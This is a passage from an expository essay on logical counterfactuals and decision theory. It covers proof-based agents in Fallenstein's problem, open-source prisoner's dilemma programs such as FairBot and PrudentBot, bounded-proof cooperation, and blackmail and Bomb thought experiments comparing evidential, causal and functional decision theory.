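| 3 and above | action 2 | 0 |

PA proves that action 2 pays 0. If PA were inconsistent, the agent would take action 1. So if it takes action 2, PA is consistent and action 2 is the wrong choice. The agent finds only this proof, so it takes action 2 because of it and gets 0.

The point of the example survives this correction. Action 1 pays 0 at level 0 and 10 at level 2, so the counterfactuals about it are ambiguous. The case is not even sufficiently informative, and nobody who applied the test would expect the agent to do well. (If the agent checked action 2 first, PA would prove that action 1 pays 10, and the agent would take it.)

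The test also gives no answer about the program that always returns Low. In the discussion of *A different angle on UDT*, Soares described a variant with two such programs, only one of them the agent. Supposing that "the program that returns Low" returns High could mean changing only the other program, which gives no outcome, changing only the agent, which gives 3, or changing both, which gives 1. Soares did not think any of these readings was objectively correct. He compared the choice between them to asking whether a causal decision theorist should cooperate with a copy. In his view, that depends on whether one thinks it is possible to change one player's move without changing the other's.

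Soares felt that a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals should identify High as the original program's best option, but he doubted that this was possible, or even meaningful, without a better account of what an agent is.

A commenter on *Third-person counterfactuals* suggested relaxing the test so that an action counts as leading to an outcome if the implication follows from PA together with some true statement that does not rule out the action. A reply added that it is enough to consider the consistency axioms. It also sketched an agent that would search in PA, move to PA+1 if the counterfactuals were ambiguous, and so on up to some limit.

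The relaxed test correctly shows that the agent made the wrong choice in the problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent. PA+1 excludes level 0, so the only remaining row with action 1 is level 2, where the payoff is 10. The test now gives 10 for action 1 and 0 for action 2.

It does not help with Fallenstein's problem. For the agent that checks action 1 first, PA already gives 0 unambiguously, and PA+1 refutes the action. For the agent that checks action 2 first, PA and PA+1 both give 0, and PA+2 refutes the action. No theory in the sequence gives 10, because the agent never takes action 1 in a row where the payoff is 10.

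### Giving the agent stronger axioms

Those calculations used stronger axioms to evaluate an agent that still searched in PA. Fallenstein's post states both that an agent searching in a stronger theory still takes action 2 and that the proof works only for PA, so an agent with stronger axioms would need an analogous problem of its own. These statements are incompatible, but each is correct for one order of search. The table shows an agent that uses PA+1, while the payoff still depends on what PA proves.

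| Level | Checks action 1 first | Payoff | Checks action 2 first | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | 0 | action 2 | 5 |
| 1 | action 1 | 10 | action 2 | 5 |
| 2 | action 1 | 10 | action 1 | 0 |
| 3 and above | action 1 | 10 | action 2 | 5 |

An agent that checks action 1 first takes it at level 0 and gets 0, but that level doesn't count for PA+1. At level 1 the agent has no rows to check, so it takes action 1 again. It now gets 10, because it took action 1 at level 0 and "the agent does not take action 1" no longer counts as provable. Every later check confirms that action 1 yields 10. The same holds for PA+n for every n ≥ 1. Fallenstein's definition of the agent checks action 1 first, so the second statement is correct for that agent.

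A similar problem arises for a stronger agent if action 1 has a payoff of 0 whenever PA+n proves that the agent does not take it. At every level from 0 to n, a PA+n agent that checks action 1 first gets 0 for taking it. The agent does not ignore level n, so it takes action 2 from level n + 1 on.

If the agent checks action 2 first, stronger axioms do not help even in the original problem. A PA+1 agent takes action 2 at levels 0 and 1, then tries action 1 at level 2. Since it has not taken action 1 at any lower level, it gets 0 and takes action 2 from then on. With PA+n, the agent takes action 2 at every level from 0 to n and tries action 1 only at level n + 1. Raising n makes the agent ignore more levels but delays the first attempt at action 1 by the same number, so the attempt always falls at a level the agent does not ignore. Agents of every strength therefore take action 2.

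Stronger axioms helped in Troll Bridge because the dangerous levels were the same whatever the agent did. In Fallenstein's problem, the level at which action 1 yields 0 depends on when the agent first takes that action.

A designer who knew the problem could have the agent check action 1 first, but that order fails if the two actions swap roles, so that action 1 always pays 5 and action 2 pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take it. In this second problem, an agent that checks action 1 first takes action 1, however strong its axioms. So every best-first agent with a fixed order of search, whatever n it uses, gets 5 in at least one of the two problems, although 10 is available in both.

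## The prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other's code

In Fallenstein's problem, the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent. The same is true when an opponent reads the agent's code and searches for proofs about the agent's move. People have studied this case most closely in the prisoner's dilemma, where two programs receive each other's source code and play once. The payoffs are again 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

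The simplest programs ignore the code they receive. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. CliqueBot cooperates exactly when the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program, because CliqueBot would defect against it. Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that even adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to end the cooperation.

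Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. They studied modal agents, whose moves depend only on what can be proved about how the opponent moves against them and against simpler modal agents. A match between two modal agents is called modal combat. Like the proof-based agent, modal agents need an oracle. The fixed point theorem guarantees that every match has exactly one result.

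### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. Since PA proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is less obvious, because each seems to be waiting for the other to commit first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what versions with a very large limit on proof length would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. Slepnev found the proof, which goes as follows.

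1. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first".
2. If PA proves B, the first FairBot cooperates, so A is true. Likewise, if PA proves A, then B is true. Both facts follow from the code, so PA proves them.
3. Suppose PA proves "A and B". Then it proves each of them separately, and by step 2 both are true.
4. PA can carry out step 3, so it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
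5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

The proof does not assume that the two programs are copies, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages. The two FairBots can even use different theories. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot whose theory includes the false axiom that PA is inconsistent still cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA+1.

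In the table of levels, FairBot cooperates with every opponent at level 0, where every statement counts as provable. At each later level, it cooperates if and only if the opponent cooperated at every lower level, so two FairBots cooperate at every level. Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at level 0 and defects from level 1 on. FairBot therefore does defect against DefectBot. This can be proved in PA+1 but not in PA, because if PA were inconsistent, FairBot would find a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and so would cooperate itself.

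### PrudentBot and the stronger theory

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which earns it 2 when defecting would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues use a joke about the common cold to answer readers who might count this in FairBot's favour. Someone with a cold would rather not infect their friends, but the virus has so far "cooperated" by not mutating into something worse. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus is CooperateBot, but nobody feels obliged to return its cooperation by spreading it.

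PrudentBot is their improvement. It cooperates only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and no program can exploit it.

The second test needs PA+1 because PA does not prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. The table compares PrudentBot with a weakened version that uses PA for both tests. Like the other tables in this section, it is a hand calculation from the definitions.

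| Level | FairBot's move against DefectBot | PrudentBot's move against FairBot | Weakened version's move against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | defects | cooperates | defects |
| 2 and above | defects | cooperates | defects |

PrudentBot's second test excludes level 0, the only level at which FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. The weakened version's test includes level 0, so the weakened version defects against FairBot from level 1 on, and FairBot defects against it from level 2 on. The weakened version also defects against its own copy, because the copy also cooperates with DefectBot at level 0.

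PrudentBot has to determine whether it could defect without losing the opponent's cooperation. When it is going to cooperate, "PrudentBot defects" is a false premise. Its second test avoids this premise by checking how the opponent treats DefectBot, which really does defect. In Fallenstein's terms, PrudentBot replaces a logical counterfactual with a physical one.

Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent must consider how its opponent treats other programs if it is to defect against CooperateBot while provably cooperating with FairBot. Suppose the agent considers only how the opponent treats the agent itself. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. CooperateBot provably cooperates too, so the agent's tests give the same results for both opponents, and it cooperates with both.

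### No best modal agent

An agent can substitute DefectBot for its own defection only if the opponent treats the two alike. TrollBot, which is unrelated to the bridge, cooperates with an agent exactly when PA proves that the agent cooperates with *DefectBot*. It therefore rewards agents for letting DefectBot exploit them. More generally, Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. So no modal agent can do at least as well as every other modal agent against all opponents.

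Modal agents can also fail to cooperate with opponents that are slow to test for cooperation. WaitFairBot resembles FairBot, except that it defects at every level below some level K and tests the opponent's cooperation only from K upward. Below K, it behaves like DefectBot. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot does so from some level on, so if K is high enough, the agent is already defecting when WaitFairBot begins to test it, and the two never cooperate. PrudentBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot for this reason, though CooperateBot achieves it.

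Being safe from modal agents is also a weak guarantee. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Modal agents can respond only to behaviour, and JustBot behaves exactly like FairBot, so no modal agent exploits it. But a program can exploit JustBot by recognising FairBot's code, cooperating with FairBot, and defecting against every other program.

Barasz and colleagues did not rule out some other useful definition of the best modal agent, and they thought nobody should expect to meet TrollBot or JustBot in nature. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because perfectly reliable exchange of source code is so artificial.

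### The proof-based agent against its copy

FairBot and PrudentBot were designed for this game, but the proof-based agent has to work out everything from the payoffs and the two programs. It gets a payoff of 2 against an exact copy of itself, as the first table of its moves showed for an agent that checks cooperation first.

Checking defection first gives the same result. At level 0 the agent accepts "if I defect, I get 3", defects, and gets 1. At level 1 it accepts "if I cooperate, I get 3", which has no counterexample yet, and gets 2. From level 2 on it accepts "if I cooperate, I get 2", which is correct.

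Both players must use the same order, though. Suppose one checks cooperation first and the other checks defection first. Between levels 0 and 3 they go through all four combinations of moves, so each player's payoffs include both 0 and 2 for cooperating and both 1 and 3 for defecting. From level 4 on, every implication on both lists has a counterexample, so both players take their default actions. If the default is the first action on the list, as Soares and Fallenstein define it, one player cooperates and the other defects.

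The agent therefore succeeds against its copy only if PA can prove that the two moves are equal. This requirement is looser than CliqueBot's because the copy's code can look different, but small differences in how the players reason can still prevent cooperation.

### The proof-based agent against FairBot

FairBot cooperates with any agent that provably cooperates with it. CooperateBot, which always cooperates and does no reasoning, gets a payoff of 2 against FairBot, but the proof-based agent does not.

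Suppose PA proved that the agent cooperates. Then FairBot would cooperate, and PA would prove that too. PA would therefore prove "if the agent defects, it gets 3", both because FairBot cooperates and, by explosion, because the agent does not defect. The agent looks for a proof that some action brings 3 before it looks for a proof that one brings 2. It would not find a proof that cooperating brings 3, since cooperating would bring 2 and PA proves only truths. So it would find the proof about defecting, and defect. But then PA's theorem that the agent cooperates would be false, which is impossible. So PA does not prove that the agent cooperates, and FairBot defects.

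The agent can now get at most 1. What it does get depends on the order of its search.

| Level | Agent that checks cooperation first | FairBot | Agent's payoff | Agent that checks defection first | FairBot | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | 2 | defects | cooperates | 3 |
| 1 | defects | cooperates | 3 | defects | defects | 1 |
| 2 | defects | defects | 1 | cooperates | defects | 0 |
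| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | cooperates | defects | 0 |
| 4 and above | default action | defects | 1 if the default is to defect, otherwise 0 | cooperates | defects | 0 |

At level 0, PA counts as inconsistent, so FairBot cooperates with everyone, and this affects both halves of the table. In the right half, the agent defects at level 0 and gets 3, which supports "if I defect, I get 3" for one more level. In the left half, the agent cooperates at level 0, so "the agent cooperates" still counts as provable at level 1. FairBot therefore cooperates again, and the agent, which now defects, gets 3.

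By level 4, the agent that checks cooperation first has received two different payoffs for each move. PA proves no payoff for either move, so the agent takes its default action. Under Soares and Fallenstein's rule, the default is cooperation, which gets 0; defaulting to defection would get 1.

The agent that checks defection first cooperates *because* it has proved that cooperating brings 0. If FairBot cooperates, PA has proved that the agent cooperates, so PA also proves "if the agent defects, it gets 3". That is the first implication on the agent's list, so the agent defects. Therefore, if the agent cooperates, FairBot defects and the agent gets 0. PA proves no single payoff for defecting, so the agent cooperates because 0 is the best payoff it can prove.

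Barasz and colleagues describe the prisoner's dilemma with exchanged source code as analogous to Newcomb's problem, and here the correspondence is exact. FairBot corresponds to a predictor that fills the second box only if PA proves that the agent will take that box alone. Taking one box corresponds to cooperating, and the four payoffs come in the same order. When Fallenstein and Soares ran their program on this version of Newcomb's problem, the output showed that the agent takes its default action, which exposed the error in their whiteboard proof.

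Stronger axioms do not raise the agent's payoff to 2. If it searches for proofs in PA+n, it can still prove everything PA proves, so the argument above still applies. An agent that uses PA+1 and checks defection first does at least defect, which gives it a payoff of 1.

### Problems that reward being predictable

The optimality theorem does not cover FairBot, because FairBot's move depends on whether the agent's action is provable. Patrick LaVictoire, working with Marcello Herreshoff, showed that no similar theorem can hold for such problems in general. Their example uses two problems in which the agent goes left or right. One rewards the agent exactly when PA proves that it goes left, and the other exactly when PA proves that it goes right. An agent can win either problem by always going in the rewarded direction, but no modal decision theory wins both.

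The reason is that all of the theory's tests succeed at level 0 in both problems, so it makes the same move there in both. If that move is left, PA cannot prove that the theory goes right in the second problem, whatever it does at higher levels.

The table of levels indicates that the obstacle remains even when the problems test provability in a stronger theory, such as PA+100, although a comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests otherwise. If the problems test provability in PA+M, both give the reward at every level from 0 to M, whatever the agent does. An agent that knows a problem only through provable statements about its outcome therefore finds no difference between the two by level M, and makes the same move in both. Level M still counts toward provability in PA+M, so the agent fails in one of them. A program that could read the word "left" or "right" in the problem's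 code would succeed in both.

The post itself discusses a more hopeful conjecture of LaVictoire's about an "escalating" version of the proof-based agent. This agent adds a consistency axiom for each new search so that later searches can prove that earlier ones failed. Its payoff depends on its action and on what a predictor with a much stronger theory proves about that action. LaVictoire conjectured that the predictor would be right about the agent, and that the agent would choose the best action given a correct prediction.

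Both parts are false. In the first counterexample, the safe action always pays 5. The risky action pays 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes the safe action, and 0 otherwise. The agent takes the safe action, but PA+100 does not prove that it does. At level 100, PA+100 counts as inconsistent, so it counts as proving that the agent takes the safe action. The risky action therefore pays 10 there, and the agent takes it.

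The second counterexample swaps the 10 and the 0, making it Fallenstein's problem with a stronger theory as the judge. The agent again gets 5 when it could get 10. To predict the agent in every case, the post suggests using a predictor that has access to all true statements of the form "every number has this checkable property", including all the true consistency statements.

The same limit applies to FairBot. As *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* implies, some PA+n proves what the agent does against FairBot. In the right half of the table, PA+2 proves that the agent cooperates. But a FairBot that used PA+2 would be a different opponent, one that cooperates with everyone at levels 0, 1 and 2. Against it, the agent would keep defecting until level 3, and the agent's move would settle only at level 4. Whichever theory FairBot uses, the agent starts cooperating at too high a level for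 that theory to prove that it cooperates.

### The counterfactual or the unpredictability

One could blame the implication "if I defect, I get 3", which holds FairBot's move fixed even though FairBot cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate. Under a sensible logical counterfactual, if the agent had defected, PA would not have proved that it cooperates, so FairBot would have defected and the payoff would have been 1. An agent that compared this 1 with the 2 it would get by cooperating would cooperate.

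Yet PA does not prove the offending implication in either half of the table. The agent that checks cooperation first finds no proof about either move. The agent that checks defection first proves only that cooperating brings 0, and the premise is true because this agent does cooperate. Under Fallenstein's test, the counterfactuals about defecting are ambiguous in both cases, so the test does flag the problem here. Against FairBot the agent has no definite belief about defecting, whereas in Troll Bridge it had a definite but wrong belief about the action it rejected.

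The implication lowers the agent's payoff without being proved. If PA proved that the agent cooperates, the agent would act on the implication, and this prevents PA from proving that the agent cooperates. The counterfactual therefore explains why the agent is unpredictable and so receives a low payoff.

Better counterfactuals are not always enough, however. In LaVictoire's pair of problems, the outcome depends on an action only through whether it is provable, and the agent loses one of the rewards because of its move at level 0, before any of its conditionals can distinguish the problems. Better counterfactuals would not be enough against FairBot either, unless PA could prove that the agent's reasoning leads it to cooperate. The agent that checks defection first does cooperate, and FairBot defects against it only because PA cannot prove this. An opponent that cooperated without proof would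 risk being exploited, even if requiring proof seems too strict here.

### Proofs of limited length

No real program has an oracle, so Critch replaced FairBot with a version that tries every proof of up to k characters and defects if none of them proves that its opponent cooperates. His version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that two such programs cooperate if k is large enough. The programs can have different code and different limits, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and allows some extra proof length for opponents with long code.

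How large k must be is an open problem. Levine (2026) lists it in *Math for AI safety* and suggests starting with a small proof system and two given programs, and recording the smallest k at which the programs cooperate.

Limits on proof length also change the match between the proof-based agent and FairBot, because one player can now have more computing power than the other. The following argument is a sketch, not a result from the literature. Suppose FairBot's limit is large enough for it to trace the agent's entire computation. FairBot can then discover whether the agent cooperates, so "if I cooperate, I get 2" should have a short proof. The agent finds no proof that either move brings 3, since acting on such a proof would make its conclusion false. It therefore cooperates and gets 2.

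If instead the agent can trace FairBot's entire search, it can prove what FairBot does before choosing. If FairBot found a proof that the agent cooperates, the agent would know this and defect, so FairBot finds none, and both defect. The agent therefore gets 1, whereas an agent with less computing power gets 2. Adding consistency axioms to FairBot's theory never had this effect, because the agent's behaviour at low levels shifted along with FairBot's.

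PrudentBot is harder to adapt to a limit on proof length. It must prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and for an opponent like FairBot, this means proving that the opponent's search for a proof fails. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* shows that a proof of failure cannot always be as short as the limit on the search. Consider a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false, so it defects. If every failed search had a proof of failure within the same limit, there would be a proof of at most k symbols that this program defects. The program would then find that proof and cooperate, which is a contradiction.

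In the unlimited case, PrudentBot solved this problem by using PA+1. Programs with limits can only search longer. How much longer depends on how many symbols a theory needs to prove that none of its own proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. This is an open question, and the results of several matches in the paper depend on the answer, so the paper gives those results under both possibilities.

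The paper settles a match that earlier work had left open. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is the limited FairBot. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. The proof system treats the two actions symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping them in the two programs turns each program into the other. Their moves against each other must therefore be opposite, and since DupocBot cannot be exploited, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Without limits, the levels give the same answer.

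The paper checks its results in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, and language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. It also simulates populations in which successful programs become more common, using eight kinds of program, including DupocBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. Every population sampled ended in full cooperation under one answer to the open question about proof length, and 95.9% did under the other.

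### Running the opponent instead of proving things about it

A program can also simulate its opponent. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish, so in the simplest version, each program cooperates with some small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent's play against it and copies the result. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) proves that programs of this general kind, given a shared source of random numbers, can support a wide range of outcomes in games with any number of players. The outcome must be one that some mixture of the players' actions could produce, and it must give each player more than the others could limit that player to. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions. According to Levine, advocates of simulation consider it more robust and easier to think about than the argument from Löb's theorem.

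The proof-based agent does well against such an opponent if the simulation has the same oracle and outcomes are average payoffs. Cooperating earns 2, because the opponent cooperates whether or not it simulates. Defecting earns 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. These payoffs hold at every level, so PA proves both, and the agent cooperates as long as ε is less than a half. The premise "the agent defects" is false here, as it is in the match with FairBot, but it does no harm because this opponent responds to what the agent does rather than to what PA can prove about it.

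Recent work has moved further from formal proof. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests language models in games where players submit programs that read each other's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters, so that a player responds to what the opponent's code appears to do. Such a player can cooperate without first proving a theorem about its opponent, but it can also misread the code and might then defect even against an agent that always cooperates.

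## A blackmailer who has read the agent's code

FairBot's prediction changed the agent's payoff, but not what the agent saw before it moved. A blackmailer who has read the agent's code can use a prediction of the agent's behavior to decide whether to threaten it. Supposing that the agent acts differently may then contradict something the agent has already observed. Soares and Fallenstein describe two such cases, both involving an honest AI researcher who has the source code of an agent that has grown rich on the stock market. For simplicity, the researcher is assumed to predict the agent perfectly, by whatever method.

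### A message that brings payers good news

In the Evidential Blackmail problem, the agent has heard a rumour about the head of a company it has invested in. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher then sends the message if there is a scandal and the agent would not pay, or if there is no scandal and the agent would pay. The message explains this rule and asks for the money.

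When the message arrives, an agent that follows evidential decision theory pays. It conditions on the message and on each action in turn. If it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million.

Both conditionals are correct. They follow from the rule and the message, so an agent that took the message as an axiom and searched for proofs would find proofs of both. But they make the scandal look like a result of refusing, when refusing has no effect on it. The researcher knew whether there was a scandal before writing, and the agent's policy affects only whether the message arrives.

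| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | no message, loses $150 million | message, loses $100 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that would refuse | message, loses $150 million | no message, loses nothing | $0.6 million |

A defender of evidential decision theory could answer that, among agents that receive the message, payers lose less than refusers. That is true, but it compares payers who have no scandal with refusers who have one. It leaves out the refusers without a scandal, who lose nothing, because they never receive the message.

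Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, retell the problem as XOR Blackmail ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two"), with a termite infestation in place of the scandal. They argue that the usual repairs to evidential decision theory fail in this case. The "tickle defence" works in the smoking lesion story, where an agent that has already noticed its craving to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking. In XOR Blackmail, an agent with perfect knowledge of its own inclinations still pays, because the message and the payment together imply that there are no termites. Another repair, ratification, tests whether the agent would still endorse an action once it knew it was going to take it. Paying passes this test. The agent would refuse only if it were already certain of refusing, and then only because it could not condition on paying.

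### A threat that only payers receive

In Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher has a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both the researcher and the agent at least $150 million. After release, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher doesn't want the crash, so they release the virus only if they are quite sure the agent will pay.

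Once the virus is out, paying loses $100 million and refusing loses $150 million or more, so causal decision theory recommends paying. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that would refuse never faces the virus and loses nothing.

Evidential decision theory also recommends paying. If the researcher predicts perfectly, no agent ever sees the virus and refuses, so the expected loss from refusing is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares define evidential decision theory so that it ignores actions with probability zero, which leaves only paying. If the researcher has a tiny chance of error, the agent can condition on refusing, but it then expects to lose $150 million by doing so.

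An agent that follows functional decision theory considers what would happen if its decision procedure returned "refuse" when it saw the virus. The researcher would have predicted this and withheld the virus, and the agent would have lost nothing, so it refuses.

The three theories differ in which facts they let vary with the action. In Evidential Blackmail, the researcher's rule connects the action to whether there is a scandal, whether the message arrived, and whether the prediction was right. If the action changes, at least one of these facts must change too.

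| Theory | Evidential Blackmail | Counterfactual Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | pays; the scandal varies | pays; whether the prediction was right varies |
| Causal | refuses; whether the prediction was right varies | pays; whether the prediction was right varies |
| Functional | refuses; whether the message arrived varies | refuses; whether the virus is out varies |

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with two agents whose houses have termites. Both have received the letter and refused to pay. The causal agent says that if it had paid, the letter would still have come, the house would still have termites, and it would also have lost the money. That would mean the perfect predictor had made a mistake. The functional agent says that if it had paid, the house would still have termites but the letter would never have come.

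### Observations that could not have occurred

Counterfactual Blackmail therefore involves a false premise about a program's input, whereas the earlier false premises were about a program's output. If the researcher predicts perfectly, an agent that refuses will never see the virus. When that agent works out how to respond to the virus, it is reasoning about a situation that its own policy makes impossible.

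The agent still needs an answer for the input "the virus is out", even if that input never arrives, because its code determines what it would return and the researcher acts on that answer. Soares and Fallenstein describe the agent as acting, in a sense, as if it could not tell whether it was really seeing the virus or was only part of the researcher's prediction.

Their remedy is policy selection. The agent compares plans that assign an action to every possible observation, picks the best one, and follows it whatever it sees, instead of choosing an action after an observation. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the plan to refuse loses nothing and the plan to pay loses $100 million. The same method would make an evidential agent refuse in the first problem, since it would compare $0.6 million with $100.2 million.

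Policy selection is not always enough for a causal agent. In a variant called Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code, and the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. Because the researcher predicts from the old code, rewriting has no causal effect on the prediction, so a causal agent sees no benefit in becoming an agent that refuses to pay. If it is sure that the researcher will blackmail it anyway, it would even give up $49 million to avoid the rewrite, because paying the blackmailer costs $50 million less than suffering the crash. It would see the benefit of rewriting itself only by using a logical counterfactual, in which the copy of its algorithm in the researcher's prediction also chooses the rewrite.

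Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most people can avoid supposing something mathematically impossible here. Someone who doesn't know which algorithm they follow can suppose that "my algorithm, whichever it is, refuses", which could have been true. This removes the impossible premise about the algorithm's output, but they must still disregard the virus in front of them.

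If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, the observation becomes unlikely instead of impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version in which the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in damage. Suppose the blackmailer mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the functional agent refuses, even when it holds the letter and knows the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate is above 0.1%, it pays. They give 0.011% as an example of a rate at which it pays, but the calculation requires 0.11%. With the amounts in Counterfactual Blackmail, the agent would refuse as long as the researcher mistook fewer than two-thirds of refusers for payers.

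### Whether the agent can choose not to be blackmailed

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz considers it insane to refuse once the threat has arrived. He imagines someone who could avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz replies that not being blackmailed "isn't on the table" for someone who has already been threatened.

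He also finds a problem in how functional decision theory describes its own supposition. The theory favours refusing because of a scenario in which the agent receives no threat and so never refuses anything. Supposing that the agent refuses would give a scenario in which it does refuse, so the supposition must instead be that the theory gives the answer "refuse" for this situation.

The supposition can even contradict the agent's observation that he exists. In Schwarz's example, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So the theory advises him to have children. But he exists whatever he decides, and following the theory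 gives him a much worse life than an agent who follows causal decision theory would have.

Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Each side can also claim that its agents do better, since agents that pay lose less once they have been threatened, but agents that would refuse receive fewer threats. He suggests that an agent can resist blackmail without supposing anything impossible. A causal agent with enough pride would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than pay, and a blackmailer who knew this would not threaten it.

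Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal agents rely on impossible scenarios too. A causal agent imagines outwitting a perfect predictor, while a functional agent imagines having seen something other than what it saw. They prefer the functional agent's kind of impossibility because agents that use it lose less money. This reply works best when the predictor is perfect. If the predictor can make mistakes, the causal agent's scenario is possible, and the agent may have clear evidence that it is in that scenario.

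### The bomb in the left-hand box

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes such a case, called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she predicted "right" and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

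According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends the left box. If the agent's algorithm returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "left" too, so there would have been no bomb and the agent would have saved $100. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left box carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of death, while a policy of taking the right box costs $100 for certain. The first policy looks better unless death is at least as bad as losing $10²⁶. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend the right box.

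MacAskill's objection rests on his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent that is certain of its situation and of each action's payoff should take the action with the highest payoff. The bomb is in plain sight, so taking the left box violates this principle. Bomb is also a harder case for functional decision theory than Counterfactual Blackmail with a perfect predictor, because an agent that plans to take the left box could actually face the bomb, while an agent that plans to refuse the blackmailer never has to carry out its plan.

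Demski replied that a decision problem should come with a "construction", a well-defined way of putting agents into the situation, and that one should judge agents by how they do across the whole construction. Nearly all agents that would take the left box find no bomb there and keep their $100. He compares an agent that complains on seeing the bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. This defence doesn't need a logical counterfactual, because it compares two strategies using ordinary probabilities. If the predictor were perfect, no construction could put an agent that takes the left box in front of a bomb.

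MacAskill objected that judging choices by earlier probabilities would make an agent ignore what it learns. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but prefers hummus after tasting both, would have to choose avocado. Demski answered that the best plan in advance is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to like, which already uses the new information. That answers the sandwich example but not the bomb example. The comparison with the gambler is also imperfect, because the gambler has already lost, whereas the agent can still take the right box and live.

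A commenter in the same discussion asked what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, it takes the left box. A real agent that sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made one of her rare mistakes, and updateless decision theory recommends the right box. The objection therefore works only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) settles this by stating that the predictor considered what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in the left box.

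In that version, the agent cannot tell whether it is the real person or the simulation. A selfish agent might reason that it should take the right box, because the left box will kill it if it is real, and its choice doesn't matter to it if it is a simulation that is about to end anyway. Updateless decision theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter considered this a problem for a theory of human choice, but not for an AI, which doesn't need selfish values. Another participant pointed out that even a selfish person would want to commit to the left box before looking. The commenter agreed, but thought that someone who hadn't committed could still rationally take the right box, and the other participant accepted this.

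MacAskill proposes judging actions and dispositions separately, each by its causal effects. It can then be right to be the sort of agent that refuses blackmail and also to pay once a threat arrives. This explains much of the appeal of refusing without supposing that anything the agent sees is false. But it does not help in Retro Blackmail. Once the researcher has the agent's original code, becoming an agent that refuses no longer prevents the threat, so judging by causal effects favours the disposition to pay too.

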